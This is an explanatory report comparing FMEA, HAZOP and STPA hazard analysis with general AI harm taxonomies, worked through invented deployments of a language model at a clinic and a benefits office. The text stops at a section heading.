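# Hazard analysis of AI deployments: STPA, HAZOP and FMEA compared with general harm taxonomies

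## Hazards, harm taxonomies and use contexts

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering used to identify, before an accident happens, how a particular system could cause harm. Engineers developed its methods for chemical plants, aircraft and weapons, and some now apply three of them to artificial intelligence (AI). In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part or step can fail and rank them. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which dates from the 1960s, a team goes through a process with prompts such as "more" or "late" and asks what each deviation would do. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the newest of the three, is used to find ways that control over a system can be inadequate even when no part breaks. An organisation that wants to assess an AI system can also take the easier option of working through a general list of AI harms.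 Which approach better identifies the hazards of a single deployment depends a good deal on what "better" means, and on a few words that engineers and AI researchers use differently.

### One model in two places

Take two invented deployments of one language model, as illustrations.

At a clinic, the model drafts replies to messages patients send through the clinic's website. A nurse reads each draft alongside the patient's record and edits it, sends it, or passes the message to a doctor. At a benefits office, the same model answers claimants' questions directly but does not decide claims. Staff do not read its answers, and they learn of a bad one only if a claimant complains.

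Suppose the model makes the same mistake in both places and overlooks a hospital stay that the writer mentions. The patient writes that her calf has been sore and swollen since she came home from an operation last week. The draft treats this as an ordinary strain and recommends rest. A swollen calf after surgery can mean a blood clot, which can kill. But the operation is in the record, so the nurse has a fair chance of noticing the mistake, and a doctor can see the patient that day. The claimant writes that he returned a form late because he was in hospital. The model tells him that a late form ends the payment, but leaves out an exception for people in hospital. He believes it and lets the claim go. His life is not in danger, though he may fall behind with the rent, and nobody at the office will hear of the mistake because he doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

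Systems similar to both arrangements are already in use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counted 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, published between 2023 and 2025. Some covered live pilots, in which clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) asked six cancer doctors to judge GPT-4's answers to invented patient questions. The doctors reported a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 survey responses and a risk of death in one. GPT-4 is an old model, so its error rate is weak evidence about current ones, but the kind of error is of more interest. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or misstated how urgent the case was, and errors of medical knowledge were a less frequent cause of harm.

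The benefits office has a counterpart in GOV.UK Chat, which answers the British public's questions from published government guidance. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), assessors rated 90% of its answers accurate, and the inaccurate ones often answered only part of the question, as in the claimant's case. Users could not yet move from the chatbot to an adviser who knew their circumstances. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that some US states are introducing chatbots for questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The Open Data Institute (ODI) warns that misinformation in this setting could have severe and "likely invisible" consequences for the person who asked.

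### Loss, hazard and failure

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports that machine learning researchers use "harm", "failure" and "risk" without agreed definitions. Safety engineers define these terms more strictly, which is useful.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard manual for that method, defines a loss as any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as injury, property damage or a leak of sensitive information. At the clinic, the losses would include an injury that timely care could have prevented. At the benefits office, they would include an eligible person going without money. The list depends heavily on who draws it up. If the office's managers do it alone, they will probably include wasted staff time but may leave out claimants' unpaid rent.

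A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are at their worst. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and on how near the closest town is. The engineers can control the release but not the wind, so the release is the hazard. At the clinic, one hazard is that a patient with urgent symptoms has been told to wait. She may still come to no harm, because her calf may only be strained or her sister may drive her to hospital anyway. The clinic can't control either of these, but it can control the reply she receives. At the benefits office, the matching hazard is that a claimant has a wrong account of his entitlement while a deadline is running.

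Failure is a narrower idea that only partly overlaps with hazard. Ladkin quotes the engineer Nancy Leveson's 1995 definition of failure as the inability of a system or component to perform its intended function for a specified time under specified conditions. If the clinic's model goes offline for an hour, it has failed, but the nurses can write their own replies and patients may not be harmed. Safety engineers worry about the opposite case, a hazard without a failure. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived, even though every part had worked as its makers intended.

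According to Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, most problems caused by software occur when it does exactly what its developers intended, but that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. A claimant at the benefits office could lose his money without any malfunction if the model accurately reports a published rule but has no access to the page containing an exception. "Failure" is also hard to define for a language model because nobody has written down the intended answer to every possible message, and two competent nurses may disagree about whether a given draft is wrong.

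The use context of an AI system consists of the people, task, rules, software and surroundings involved in its work. The clinic and the benefits office use the same model, but their contexts have almost nothing else in common. The clinic's context includes the nurse, the number of messages in her queue, the record on her screen and the time a doctor takes to respond. The benefits office's context includes the deadlines, the rules on appeal, the complaints form and how well claimants read official English.

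### Why some people start from a list and others from the system

A harm taxonomy is a categorized list of the kinds of harm AI can cause, not tied to any particular deployment. A typical one has a few broad headings, such as discrimination, false information, loss of privacy and malicious use, with narrower types and some examples under each. It lets people in different departments, companies and countries use the same word for the same thing. One person can go through the list in an afternoon without training in safety engineering. Because the headings stay fixed, a regulator or buyer can easily compare two assessments. A good list also draws on other people's experience. For example, a nurse who has only worried about missed symptoms may see "stereotyping" on the list and think to check whether the AI's drafts are more curt to patients with foreign names.

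Both mistakes in the illustrations would fall under "false information", a heading that leaves out the nurse, the blood clot, the deadline and the complaint that nobody makes. *SAGE* (2025), which sets out a framework for testing language models, acknowledges considerable research on general harms but finds the harms of a particular application hard to enumerate. It also notes that the same test for self-harm content can give different results when the model is deployed as, for example, a cooking assistant. Context can therefore change what the model does as well as how much damage it causes.

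Safety engineers prefer to analyse the particular system because they see safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how components interact and does not belong to any single component. On this view, a model cannot be safe or unsafe on its own. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop on safe AI reached much the same view. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which is a small matter in a laboratory but a larger one in the home of someone who needs assistance.

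In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading models and had another model, OpenAI's o3, rate its safety from 1 to 7. The judge rated each answer once for a generic user and once with a profile of the person who would receive it. For highly vulnerable people, with several disadvantages at once, the profile lowered the score for the same answers from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For people with few vulnerabilities, the generic score was, if anything, too low. The researchers did not check the judge systematically against human experts, so there is little reason to trust the size of the drop, but scores for highly vulnerable people fell for all three models and in both subjects.

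The nurse who checks each draft is a part of the clinic's context that is harder to analyse, because her check can fail, and how often it fails depends on the draft. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested a similar check with 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food assistance in Los Angeles. Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% of some deliberately hard questions correctly, and chatbot suggestions raised that by 21 percentage points on average. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. On easy questions, which caseworkers usually got right alone, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds, though this figure is rough because the comparison included only four easy questions. Doctors have shown a similar weakness. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors handled 18 messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors,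 according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edit.

### What would make one assessment better than another

The most direct comparison would test whether deployments assessed with one method cause harm to fewer people than deployments assessed with another. That would require many similar deployments and years of records. Five less demanding criteria can substitute for this test.

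An assessment's coverage of real hazards is the proportion it finds of all the ways the deployment could cause harm. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because nobody has a complete list. One way around this is to have analysts assess a system that has already had an incident, without telling them about the incident, and see whether they find its causes. Leveson describes a comparison of this type at a fertiliser plant. Counting findings is a poor substitute because a long list may repeat the same hazard in different words.

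A list of hazards fits its context if its entries are relevant and specific enough to use, even if other hazards are missing. An entry about weapons instructions is probably irrelevant at the benefits office. "The model may give false information" is true there but too vague to act on. Staff can check a more specific entry, such as "The model states the rule on late forms without the exception for hospital stays."

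Traceability means that a reader can follow the line from a harm to the safeguard against it, and back. Leveson and Thomas tag each hazard with the losses to which it can lead. For the clinic, such a chain might read:

- Loss 1: a patient suffers an injury that timely care would have prevented.
- Hazard 1: a patient with urgent symptoms has a reply that advises her to wait. [Loss 1]
- Safeguard 1: a doctor sees every message that mentions a recent operation before a reply goes out. [Hazard 1]

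If the clinic later drops the safeguard to save doctors' time, anyone can look up which hazard it has left open.

Agreement between analysts is the degree to which two teams that assess the same deployment separately reach similar results. If agreement is low, the result depends on who did the analysis. But agreement is easy to overrate, because it may come from a shared starting point rather than from independent judgment. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the cancer doctors agreed poorly on clinical content when they wrote replies unaided, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.10 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When they edited the model's drafts, kappa rose to 0.52. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors had adopted the model's assessment in place of their own. A shared taxonomy could raise agreement between analysts in the same way, by giving them all the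 same headings to start from, whether or not the headings suit the case.

Hazard analysis takes staff hours and outside expertise, causes delay, and has to be repeated. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires chemical plants to update and revalidate their analyses at least every five years under its standard *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. AI deployments change faster than that. For example, the Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat so that it could switch to new models as they appeared. A two-month analysis is harder to justify if the system it describes lasts only six months.

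### Two contrasts in one

Comparisons of STPA with a harm taxonomy usually vary both the form of the method and the object of study. A taxonomy is a list of possible harms from which the analyst selects those that apply, while STPA is a procedure with questions the analyst has to answer. The object of study may be AI in general or a specific deployment, such as a system used by a particular nurse in a particular clinic.

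A hazard analysis can be specific to its context without following a structured procedure such as HAZOP or STPA. OSHA's rule accepts a checklist on the same footing as HAZOP and FMEA, provided it suits the process, but at least one member of the team must be an employee with experience of the specific process under study. A checklist used by such a team can therefore be specific to its context. An analysis that follows a structured procedure can also be generic. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. One of the resulting requirements is that safeguards must always match or exceed the capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. This is sensible, but it doesn't refer to a particular use or to the people affected, such as patients or claimants. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography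 Support* (2026) applies STPA to one particular application, so its analysis is both structured and specific to its context.

Evidence that context matters is easily mistaken for evidence that a systematic method matters, and vice versa. Kempermann and colleagues showed that knowledge of the user changes a safety judgment, but their judge followed the same scoring logic with and without the user's profile. The result therefore supports attention to context and has no bearing on STPA, HAZOP or FMEA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain of having found every significant risk. That argument would apply equally to a model with no particular users. If a team spends a week with the nurses at the clinic, carries out an STPA and finds more than a colleague who read through a taxonomy at a desk, the difference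 may come from the method or just from the week at the clinic. To tell which, the colleague with the taxonomy would need to spend the same week there.

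## How FMEA and HAZOP work

FMEA and HAZOP both divide a system into pieces and apply the same questions to each piece. An FMEA starts from failures, while a HAZOP starts from departures from the designers' intent. The clinic with the AI-drafted replies is small enough to analyse with both methods, and the scores and entries for it are illustrative.

### FMEA: from functions to scores

FMEA began in military engineering. Flaig (2015) dates its formal release to a 1949 US government procedure. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993) credits NASA, but NASA was founded in 1958, so it probably adopted the method rather than inventing it. Aerospace and car companies use FMEA widely, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s, according to *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012).

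The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) lets analysts start from either a list of physical parts or a list of the functions the system has to perform. The clinic can't take the model apart, so it would start from functions. The functions of a draft include telling the patient how soon to seek care and addressing her in a suitable tone.

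The team then asks how each function could fail. A failure mode is the way a failure shows itself. To find failure modes, the Department of Defense suggests checking whether an item could operate too early, fail to operate when it should, work intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output or produce degraded output. For example, a draft that reads well but leaves out urgent advice on chest pain is a degraded output.

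For each failure mode, the team traces the effects from the piece up to the whole system. For example, the draft lacks a sentence, the nurse sends the reply without it, and a patient having a heart attack stays at home. The team also looks for causes, which might include the patient mentioning the pain in the last line of a long message about a prescription. Finally, it notes any existing control that might catch the failure, which here is the nurse's check.

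In the version of FMEA that most people now learn, the team gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. Their product is the risk priority number (RPN), which can run from 1 to 1,000. Three rows for the clinic might look like this, with S, O and D for the three scores:

| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Control | S | O | D | RPN |
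|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise on urgency | Draft omits urgent advice on chest pain | Patient with a heart attack stays at home | Patient mentions the pain at the end of a long message | Nurse compares draft with message | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |
| Use a suitable tone | Draft is too formal | Patient finds the clinic cold | Model imitates official letters | Nurse edits draft | 2 | 9 | 6 | 108 |
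| Supply a draft | No draft appears | Nurse writes the reply herself | Model is offline | Nurse sees the gap | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |

The team gives the omission 9 for severity because it reserves 10 for failures that could harm many patients at once. The omission gets 6 for detection because nothing on the screen looks wrong, and doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues often missed such errors. The formal tone also gets 6 for detection, since a nurse with a long queue tends to leave a stiff sentence unchanged.

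The detection score rises as detection gets harder. On the scale in *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, which applies FMEA to the fairness of examinations, 1 means detection is almost certain and 10 means it is almost impossible. The scale is easy to reverse by mistake. Rismani and colleagues describe it as running from the least to the most likely detection, and a team that followed that description would give the highest priority to the failures it detects most easily.

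The last step is to recommend changes, usually starting with the highest number. For the omission, the clinic might have its software flag every message that mentions chest pain. The Department of Defense considered the greatest criticism of FMEA to be, probably, its limited use in improving designs. It blamed analyses that came too late or had too little contact with the design work.

### Why a missed heart attack ties with a stiff letter

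The first two rows have the same RPN, because 9 × 2 × 6 and 2 × 9 × 6 both equal 108. A clinic that relied on the RPN alone would have no reason to deal with the missing advice before the formal tone.

The tie comes from treating ranks as quantities. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 2, but the scale doesn't show how much worse. *Assessment of the Exposure of Turkey Farmers to Antimicrobial Resistance*, which uses FMEA for a farm hazard, calls the step from ranks to quantities arbitrary. Multiplication requires quantities, so it treats the missed heart attack as 4.5 times (9 divided by 2) as bad as the stiff letter, and the stiff letter as 4.5 times as frequent.

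The error can be large. On one common occurrence scale, a 2 stands for about one case in 150,000 and a 9 for about one in three, so the stiff letter would be 50,000 times as frequent as the omission. Because the detection scores are equal, the two failures would deserve the same priority only if one missed heart attack were as bad as 50,000 stiff letters. Most people would probably think it worse, but a team can multiply its scores without ever making that comparison.

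Such ties are common because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different RPNs. Fifteen combinations give 108. *Fuzzy Risk Evaluation in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* points out that failures with the same RPN may carry quite different risks. A one-point disagreement can also change the RPN by very different amounts. If one nurse scores the omission 3 for occurrence instead of 2, its RPN rises from 108 to 162, but if she scores it 10 for severity instead of 9, the RPN rises only to 120. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* calls the method easy to apply but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

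Defenders of FMEA can reply that a team can rank failures by severity first instead of multiplying scores. The Department of Defense's 1980 procedure did this. It had analysts sort failures into four categories, from those that may cause death or the loss of a weapon system to those that only require unscheduled repairs, and give first priority to eliminating failures in the top two. Under this procedure, the omission would be in the top category and the formal tone far below it.

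The car industry has moved in the same direction. *Combining FMEA with DEMATEL models to solve production process problems* attributes the RPN calculation to the Automotive Industry Action Group, a US trade body. According to *FMEA RPN calculator*, a web page from the maintenance technology company Sensemore, the handbook that the group now shares with its German counterpart no longer uses this calculation. Users instead look up the three ratings together in a table designed so that a low score on another rating cannot cancel out a high severity rating.

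Ranking by severity settles the tie, but it leaves the clinic with many failures rated equally severe. The Department of Defense defines severity by the worst potential consequence, and many wrong drafts could, in the worst case, kill somebody. To order those, the team has to go back to occurrence and detection, for which it has few measurements. The Reliability Analysis Center advises treating subjective numbers of this kind only as signs of relative severity. On that view, the useful product of an FMEA is the rows, and the scores are a rough guide to which rows to discuss first.

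### HAZOP: from intentions to deviations

HAZOP started at the British chemical company ICI. Crawley (2018) recalls in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* that ICI was building much larger plants in the 1960s and that some worked badly. One took about three years to reach full capacity. ICI abandoned another within six months of starting it up. In 1964, staff in its heavy organic chemicals division examined the design of a phenol plant with Method Study, a technique for questioning each step of a job. The finished method had its first trial on a boiler plant in 1968, and an industry guide followed in 1977.

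A HAZOP team first divides the system into parts small enough to describe exactly. Many practitioners, including the consultancy Primatech, call these parts nodes. In a chemical plant a node may be a pipe or a vessel, but IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the current international standard, also allows a node to be a step in a procedure, a signal in a control system or a clause in a contract. For each node, the team writes down the design intent, which is the behaviour the designer wants from it.

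The team then combines the intent with guide words such as "no", "more" and "late". Each combination that makes sense describes a deviation from the intent. In a pipe, "no" with "flow" gives "no flow". For each deviation, the team asks whether it could happen, what could cause it, what the consequences would be and which safeguards already exist.

At the clinic, one node is "draft reply reaches nurse". Its design intent might read: when the nurse opens a patient's message, she sees one complete draft reply to that message beside the patient's up-to-date record. The previous edition of the standard, BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), includes readings of the guide words for electronic systems, and these fit the node well. "More", for example, means that data arrives at a higher rate than intended, and "part of" means that the data is incomplete. Seven guide words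 give the following rows:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No draft appears | Model leaves possible emergencies to the nurse, by design | Nurse clears the finished drafts first, and the emergency waits | None |
| More | Drafts arrive faster than the nurse can read them | Messages pile up over a holiday weekend | Nurse sends drafts after a glance | Nurse can ask a colleague for help |
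| Part of | Draft lacks its last paragraph | Software cuts off long replies | Patient never sees the advice to come in | Nurse reads the draft |
| As well as | Draft also contains another patient's details | Software mixes up two open records | Patient reads a stranger's diagnosis | Nurse reads the draft |
| Other than | Draft answers a different patient's message | Software attaches it to the wrong message | Patient follows advice meant for someone else | Draft begins with a name |
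| Late | Draft arrives an hour after the message | Server is slow | Nurse waits for the draft while an urgent message goes unanswered | Nurse can write her own reply |
| Before | Draft arrives before the hospital's letter is in the record | Hospital sends its letters overnight | Draft treats a swollen calf after surgery as a strain | None |

Not every guide word is useful everywhere. BSI considers "reverse" normally irrelevant to data signals, so the clinic's team could leave it out. Crawley remembers that in the 1980s, people with only a few days' exposure to HAZOP often led the sessions. They wasted the team's time by reading out every combination of guide word and parameter, including meaningless ones. A good leader now prepares a grid of sensible combinations beforehand and stops the session when people tire.

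The entries in the table depend on who is on the team. BSI recommends at least four people and rarely more than seven, under a leader who is not closely associated with the project. The team must include both the designer's and the user's viewpoints. In the row for "no", the designer can explain that the missing draft is deliberate, because the model should not answer possible emergencies. Only the nurse can add that she works through the finished drafts first because they are quick. Identifying the hazard takes both facts, and the guide word prompts the designer and the nurse to discuss them.

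This also makes it harder to tell what the guide words contribute. Under HAZOP's own rules, the team includes someone who knows the use context, and she might have mentioned her queue in an ordinary conversation. Crawley gives an example in which a guide word seems to have helped people who already had the facts. Investigators could not explain why a water tank on an offshore platform had collapsed, even after visiting the platform, interviewing the operators and rejecting several possible sequences of events. During a HAZOP of the drawings, a guide word led one team member to realise that liquid trapped in a sloping vent line could have created a vacuum. This is only one case, and the team already knew that the tank had collapsed. Crawley thinks a HAZOP before the accident would probably have missed the problem.

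BSI also has rules for the written record. The team should list each hazard even if a safeguard already protects against it, so the row for "part of" stays in the table although the nurse reads every draft. The team can record every combination it considered or only those that revealed a problem. The full record is cumbersome, but a later reader can tell from it whether the team dismissed "before" or never considered it. That reader will know which questions to reopen if the clinic moves to a new model.

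### What each method takes for granted

FMEA requires parts or steps with defined functions. The Department of Defense expects analysts to state in advance what counts as a failure, in terms of performance and allowable limits, and the Reliability Analysis Center adds that analysts who work from functions must be able to identify each function's failure modes. This is routine for some hardware. For one type of transistor, the Center lists three failure modes: excessive leakage (57% of failures), low breakdown voltage (34%) and an open circuit (9%).

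Software has no comparable table. The Department of Defense excluded it from the 1980 procedure. In *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review of methods for nuclear plant controls, Teikari (2014) explains that the failure modes of software components are generally unknown and that analysts have to rely on experts' experience to identify them. A language model adds to the difficulty because users can ask it about anything. The clinic can define a function narrowly enough to test, such as "tell patients with chest pain to seek urgent care", but it cannot do this for every symptom a patient might describe.

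FMEA finds a hazard easily when the function is clear. To find the missing advice on chest pain, for example, the analyst only has to take a stated function and imagine the draft without it. FMEA tends to miss the emergency message that waits behind the finished drafts. The model correctly left that message to the nurse, and she worked through her queue in the usual way. Neither failed, so the analyst has no failure mode to enter. A careful team might still find the problem if it had listed "open the most urgent message first" as one of the nurse's functions, but the clinic never asked her to do that.

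FMEA also handles combinations of failures poorly. The Department of Defense tells analysts to treat each failure as the only one in the system, although they must add a second failure if the first is undetectable. Harm at the clinic usually requires two failures, an omission by the model and the nurse's failure to notice it. An analyst who applied the rule strictly would assume that the nurse's check works whenever the model goes wrong. The detection score allows for a missed check, but it combines the length of her queue, the fluency of the draft and her familiarity with the patient into a single number. That number should change if the queue doubles, but the row contains no prompt to update it.

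HAZOP requires a process with a stated intent. It assumes that a problem can arise only when something deviates from the intended design, as Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. If the stated intent is wrong or incomplete, the team applies the guide words to the wrong baseline. BSI therefore warns that a study's value depends on how completely and accurately the design is described.

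The delivery of a draft is easy to describe in this way because it has a sender, a recipient and a correct time. HAZOP therefore easily identifies the risk that a draft arrives before the hospital's letter. An FMEA team could easily overlook this risk, since the model, the record and the hospital's postal routine may all work as specified. The content of a draft is harder to describe. If the intent is "the draft is a good reply", the guide word "other than" covers every bad reply that a model could write, and the team still has to guess which ones matter.

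HAZOP tends to miss hazards that arise while everything goes to plan. Suppose patients learn that the clinic answers messages within the hour, and a man with chest pain writes to the clinic when he would once have called an ambulance. The draft reply to him reaches the nurse complete, on time and beside the right record, and the nurse tells him to call an ambulance at once, but he has already lost most of an hour. Nothing at the node has deviated from its intent. If the diagram begins with the arrival of his message, it also leaves out his decision to write. BSI lists among HAZOP's limitations that the team considers only what appears in the design description.

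The team could add the patient's decision as a node, with the intent that people in an emergency call an ambulance. The guide word "other than" would then lead the team to the man who writes a message instead. But somebody has to think of him before the guide words can help. BSI also cautions that HAZOP examines parts one at a time, while some serious hazards involve several parts at once, and advises against relying on it alone for a complex system. Among other combinations, it suggests a HAZOP of the whole process followed by an FMEA of any item whose performance proves critical. At the clinic, that item would probably be the nurse's check.

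## How STPA works

At the clinic, a man with chest pain can lose most of an hour even though every draft arrives on time and the nurse gives him the right advice. Leveson developed STPA largely for hazards like this one, in which nothing breaks or departs from the design. Analysts start with how the system is controlled, asking which people and machines are meant to keep it out of a dangerous state, what they can do, and what information they have when they act.

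### Accidents as a problem of control

STPA is based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of why accidents happen that Leveson presented in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). In older theories, an accident is the end of a chain of events, usually failures, and engineers prevent it by breaking the chain. In STAMP, an accident happens because the system did not adequately enforce some constraint on its own behaviour. Broken parts can cause this, and so can harmful interactions between parts that are working.

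Leveson's example is a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. The computer did this when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. More reliable parts would not have prevented the accident, because the design lacked a constraint that water must flow whenever catalyst does. To meet that constraint, the software must open the water valve before adding catalyst.

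A controller is a person, organisation or machine that acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller's process model is its representation of the state of that process. In a person this is a belief, while in software it may be a few stored values. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to show how a process model can go wrong. During the descent, the spacecraft's legs unfolded and vibrated, within design limits. Sensors reported the vibration as a touchdown. The computer's process model then wrongly represented the craft as landed, so the computer shut down the engines, as its specification required, and the craft fell to the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour.

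Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process and a way to observe its state. The clinic's nurse meets all four, at least when the clinic isn't busy. Staff at the benefits office have a goal and could correct a wrong answer, but they have no way to observe one.

The clinic's language model only makes suggestions, but software that advises a human controller still acts on the process indirectly, and its errors can lead to accidents. In 2004, Leveson rejected the argument that such software controls nothing.

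### A quota cut at Google

Google describes one of its own outages in these terms. Google gives some of its internal services a quota of computing resources, and a program called the quota rightsizer cuts the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021, the rightsizer received a wrong usage figure for a critical service. It calculated a new quota from that figure, as designed, and the result was far below the service's actual usage.

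Google's engineers had foreseen that a new quota might be wrong, so the system delayed each cut for several weeks to give somebody time to intervene. But it did not notify anyone that a cut was pending. The cut took effect after the delay, and a significant outage followed.

In STAMP, the wrong usage figure, which an engineer looking for a broken part would correct, matters less than the weeks the system spent in a hazardous state. During those weeks, anyone who knew about the cut could have cancelled it. Google says its engineers had worked hard on the rule for adjusting quotas but understood the feedback less well. The case illustrates STAMP well, but it is weak evidence that STPA would have prevented the outage, because Google's account does not make clear whether the engineers applied STPA to the rightsizer before or after the outage, and a usage figure is much easier to question once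 it has caused trouble.

### The clinic's losses, hazards and controllers

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and write loss scenarios. For the clinic, the first step might extend the loss and hazard already named into this list:

- Loss 1: a patient suffers an injury that timely care would have prevented.
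- Loss 2: a stranger learns private facts about a patient.
- Hazard 1: a patient with urgent symptoms has a reply that advises her to wait. [Loss 1]
- Hazard 2: a patient with urgent symptoms is waiting for a reply, and nobody at the clinic knows that the case is urgent. [Loss 1]
- Hazard 3: a patient has a reply that contains another patient's details. [Loss 2]

A hazard in STPA describes the whole system. "The draft omits a symptom" and "the nurse is tired" are possible causes of a hazard, and Leveson and Thomas leave them for later because an analyst who names causes too early can easily overlook others. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because this step should define what unsafe means. A list of more than about seven to ten hazards is usually too detailed.

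The team then turns each hazard into a constraint. For Hazard 1, the constraint is "a patient with urgent symptoms must not receive a reply advising her to wait". The team can add another constraint for when the hazard occurs anyway, which is that the clinic must find out that such a reply was sent and reach the patient. The clinic currently has no way to do this.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of controllers, the processes they control, their control actions and the feedback they receive. Controllers with more authority go higher on the page. Control actions point down and feedback points up. In words, the clinic's diagram might read:

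- The manager tells patients how soon to expect a reply and turns on drafting for particular kinds of message. She receives a weekly report on how many replies went out and how quickly.
- The nurse sends replies and passes messages to a doctor. She sees the patient's message, the record and the draft.
- The doctor calls patients in. She sees the record and the messages that the nurse passes on.
- The model supplies drafts to the nurse. It receives the patient's message and the record.
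- At the bottom is the process that all of them affect, the patient's care.

Sometimes the drawing alone reveals a flaw. Here, no arrow runs from patients who have received a reply back to the clinic. The manager learns how fast the nurse answers but not whether the answers were right, so she could shorten the promised reply time without seeing the harm this causes.

### Twenty-four questions

An unsafe control action is one that creates a hazard in some context by being absent, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. The third step is to test every control action against these four types. The clinic has six control actions:

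| Control action | Absent | Wrong | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager tells patients how soon to expect a reply | Patients do not know that nobody reads messages at night | Promise of a reply within the hour also covers people with chest pain | Notice of a holiday closure goes out after patients have written | One-hour promise stays in place while half the nurses are ill |
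| Manager turns on drafting for a kind of message | Nurse has to write every reply herself during a rush | Drafting covers patients just out of hospital, whose records are a day behind | Drafting starts before the nurse has learned what the model tends to miss | Drafting stays on after the supplier changes the model |
| Model supplies a draft | An emergency has no draft while finished drafts fill the queue | Draft recommends rest to a patient with signs of a blood clot | Draft appears before the hospital's letter is in the record | Not applicable |
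| Nurse sends a reply | Patient with urgent symptoms hears nothing | Reply recommends rest to a patient with signs of a blood clot, or contains another patient's details | Reply to an urgent message goes out the next day | Not applicable |
| Nurse passes a message to a doctor | Message about signs of a blood clot stays with the nurse | Routine messages go to a doctor who has urgent ones waiting | Urgent message goes to a doctor whose shift has ended | Not applicable |
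| Doctor calls a patient in | Patient with signs of a blood clot stays at home | Patient who needs an ambulance travels to the clinic | Patient with signs of a blood clot gets an appointment for next week | Not applicable |

The first row covers the man with chest pain. The manager's promise is a control action, so the team has to ask when making that promise would be dangerous. The HAZOP began with the arrival of the man's message and did not prompt the team to ask this. Even with STPA, the team identifies his case only if someone has included the manager in the diagram and then thinks of chest pain.

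The cells are abbreviated. A full entry names the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard, as in "the nurse sends a reply that recommends rest when the patient has signs of a blood clot [Hazard 1]". The context is the patient's real condition, not what the nurse believes it to be, because her reasons belong in the fourth step. STPA is a worst-case method, so the team includes an entry even when a safeguard already exists. For example, it includes an entry for a bad draft even though the nurse checks every draft.

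Six control actions and four types give 24 questions. Four don't apply here because sending a message or calling someone in has no duration that matters. But whether an action is dangerous depends on context. Suppose four yes-or-no facts matter: whether the case is urgent, whether the record is up to date, whether the queue is long and whether the nurse knows the patient. These can combine in 16 ways, which turns the original 24 questions into 384. A fifth would double that to 768.

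Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", and the logic is hard to fault. An action is either absent or present, and if it is present, it can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. The team has to think of the contexts, though, and has no such proof that it has found them all. Teams keep the number of contexts manageable by starting with a coarse diagram and adding detail where a hazard requires it. The clinic's diagram has one box for "the nurse" even if three nurses share the queue. Using one box saves a lot of work, but it hides the possibility that each nurse assumes another has dealt with the urgent message.

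The team writes a safety requirement by inverting an unsafe control action. The entry about the blood clot becomes "the nurse must not send a reply that recommends rest when the patient has signs of a blood clot". This requirement is useful mainly as a test, since the nurse is already trying to follow it. The clinic can put invented messages with signs of a clot into the queue and count how many receive the wrong reply.

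### Why a careful nurse would send the wrong reply

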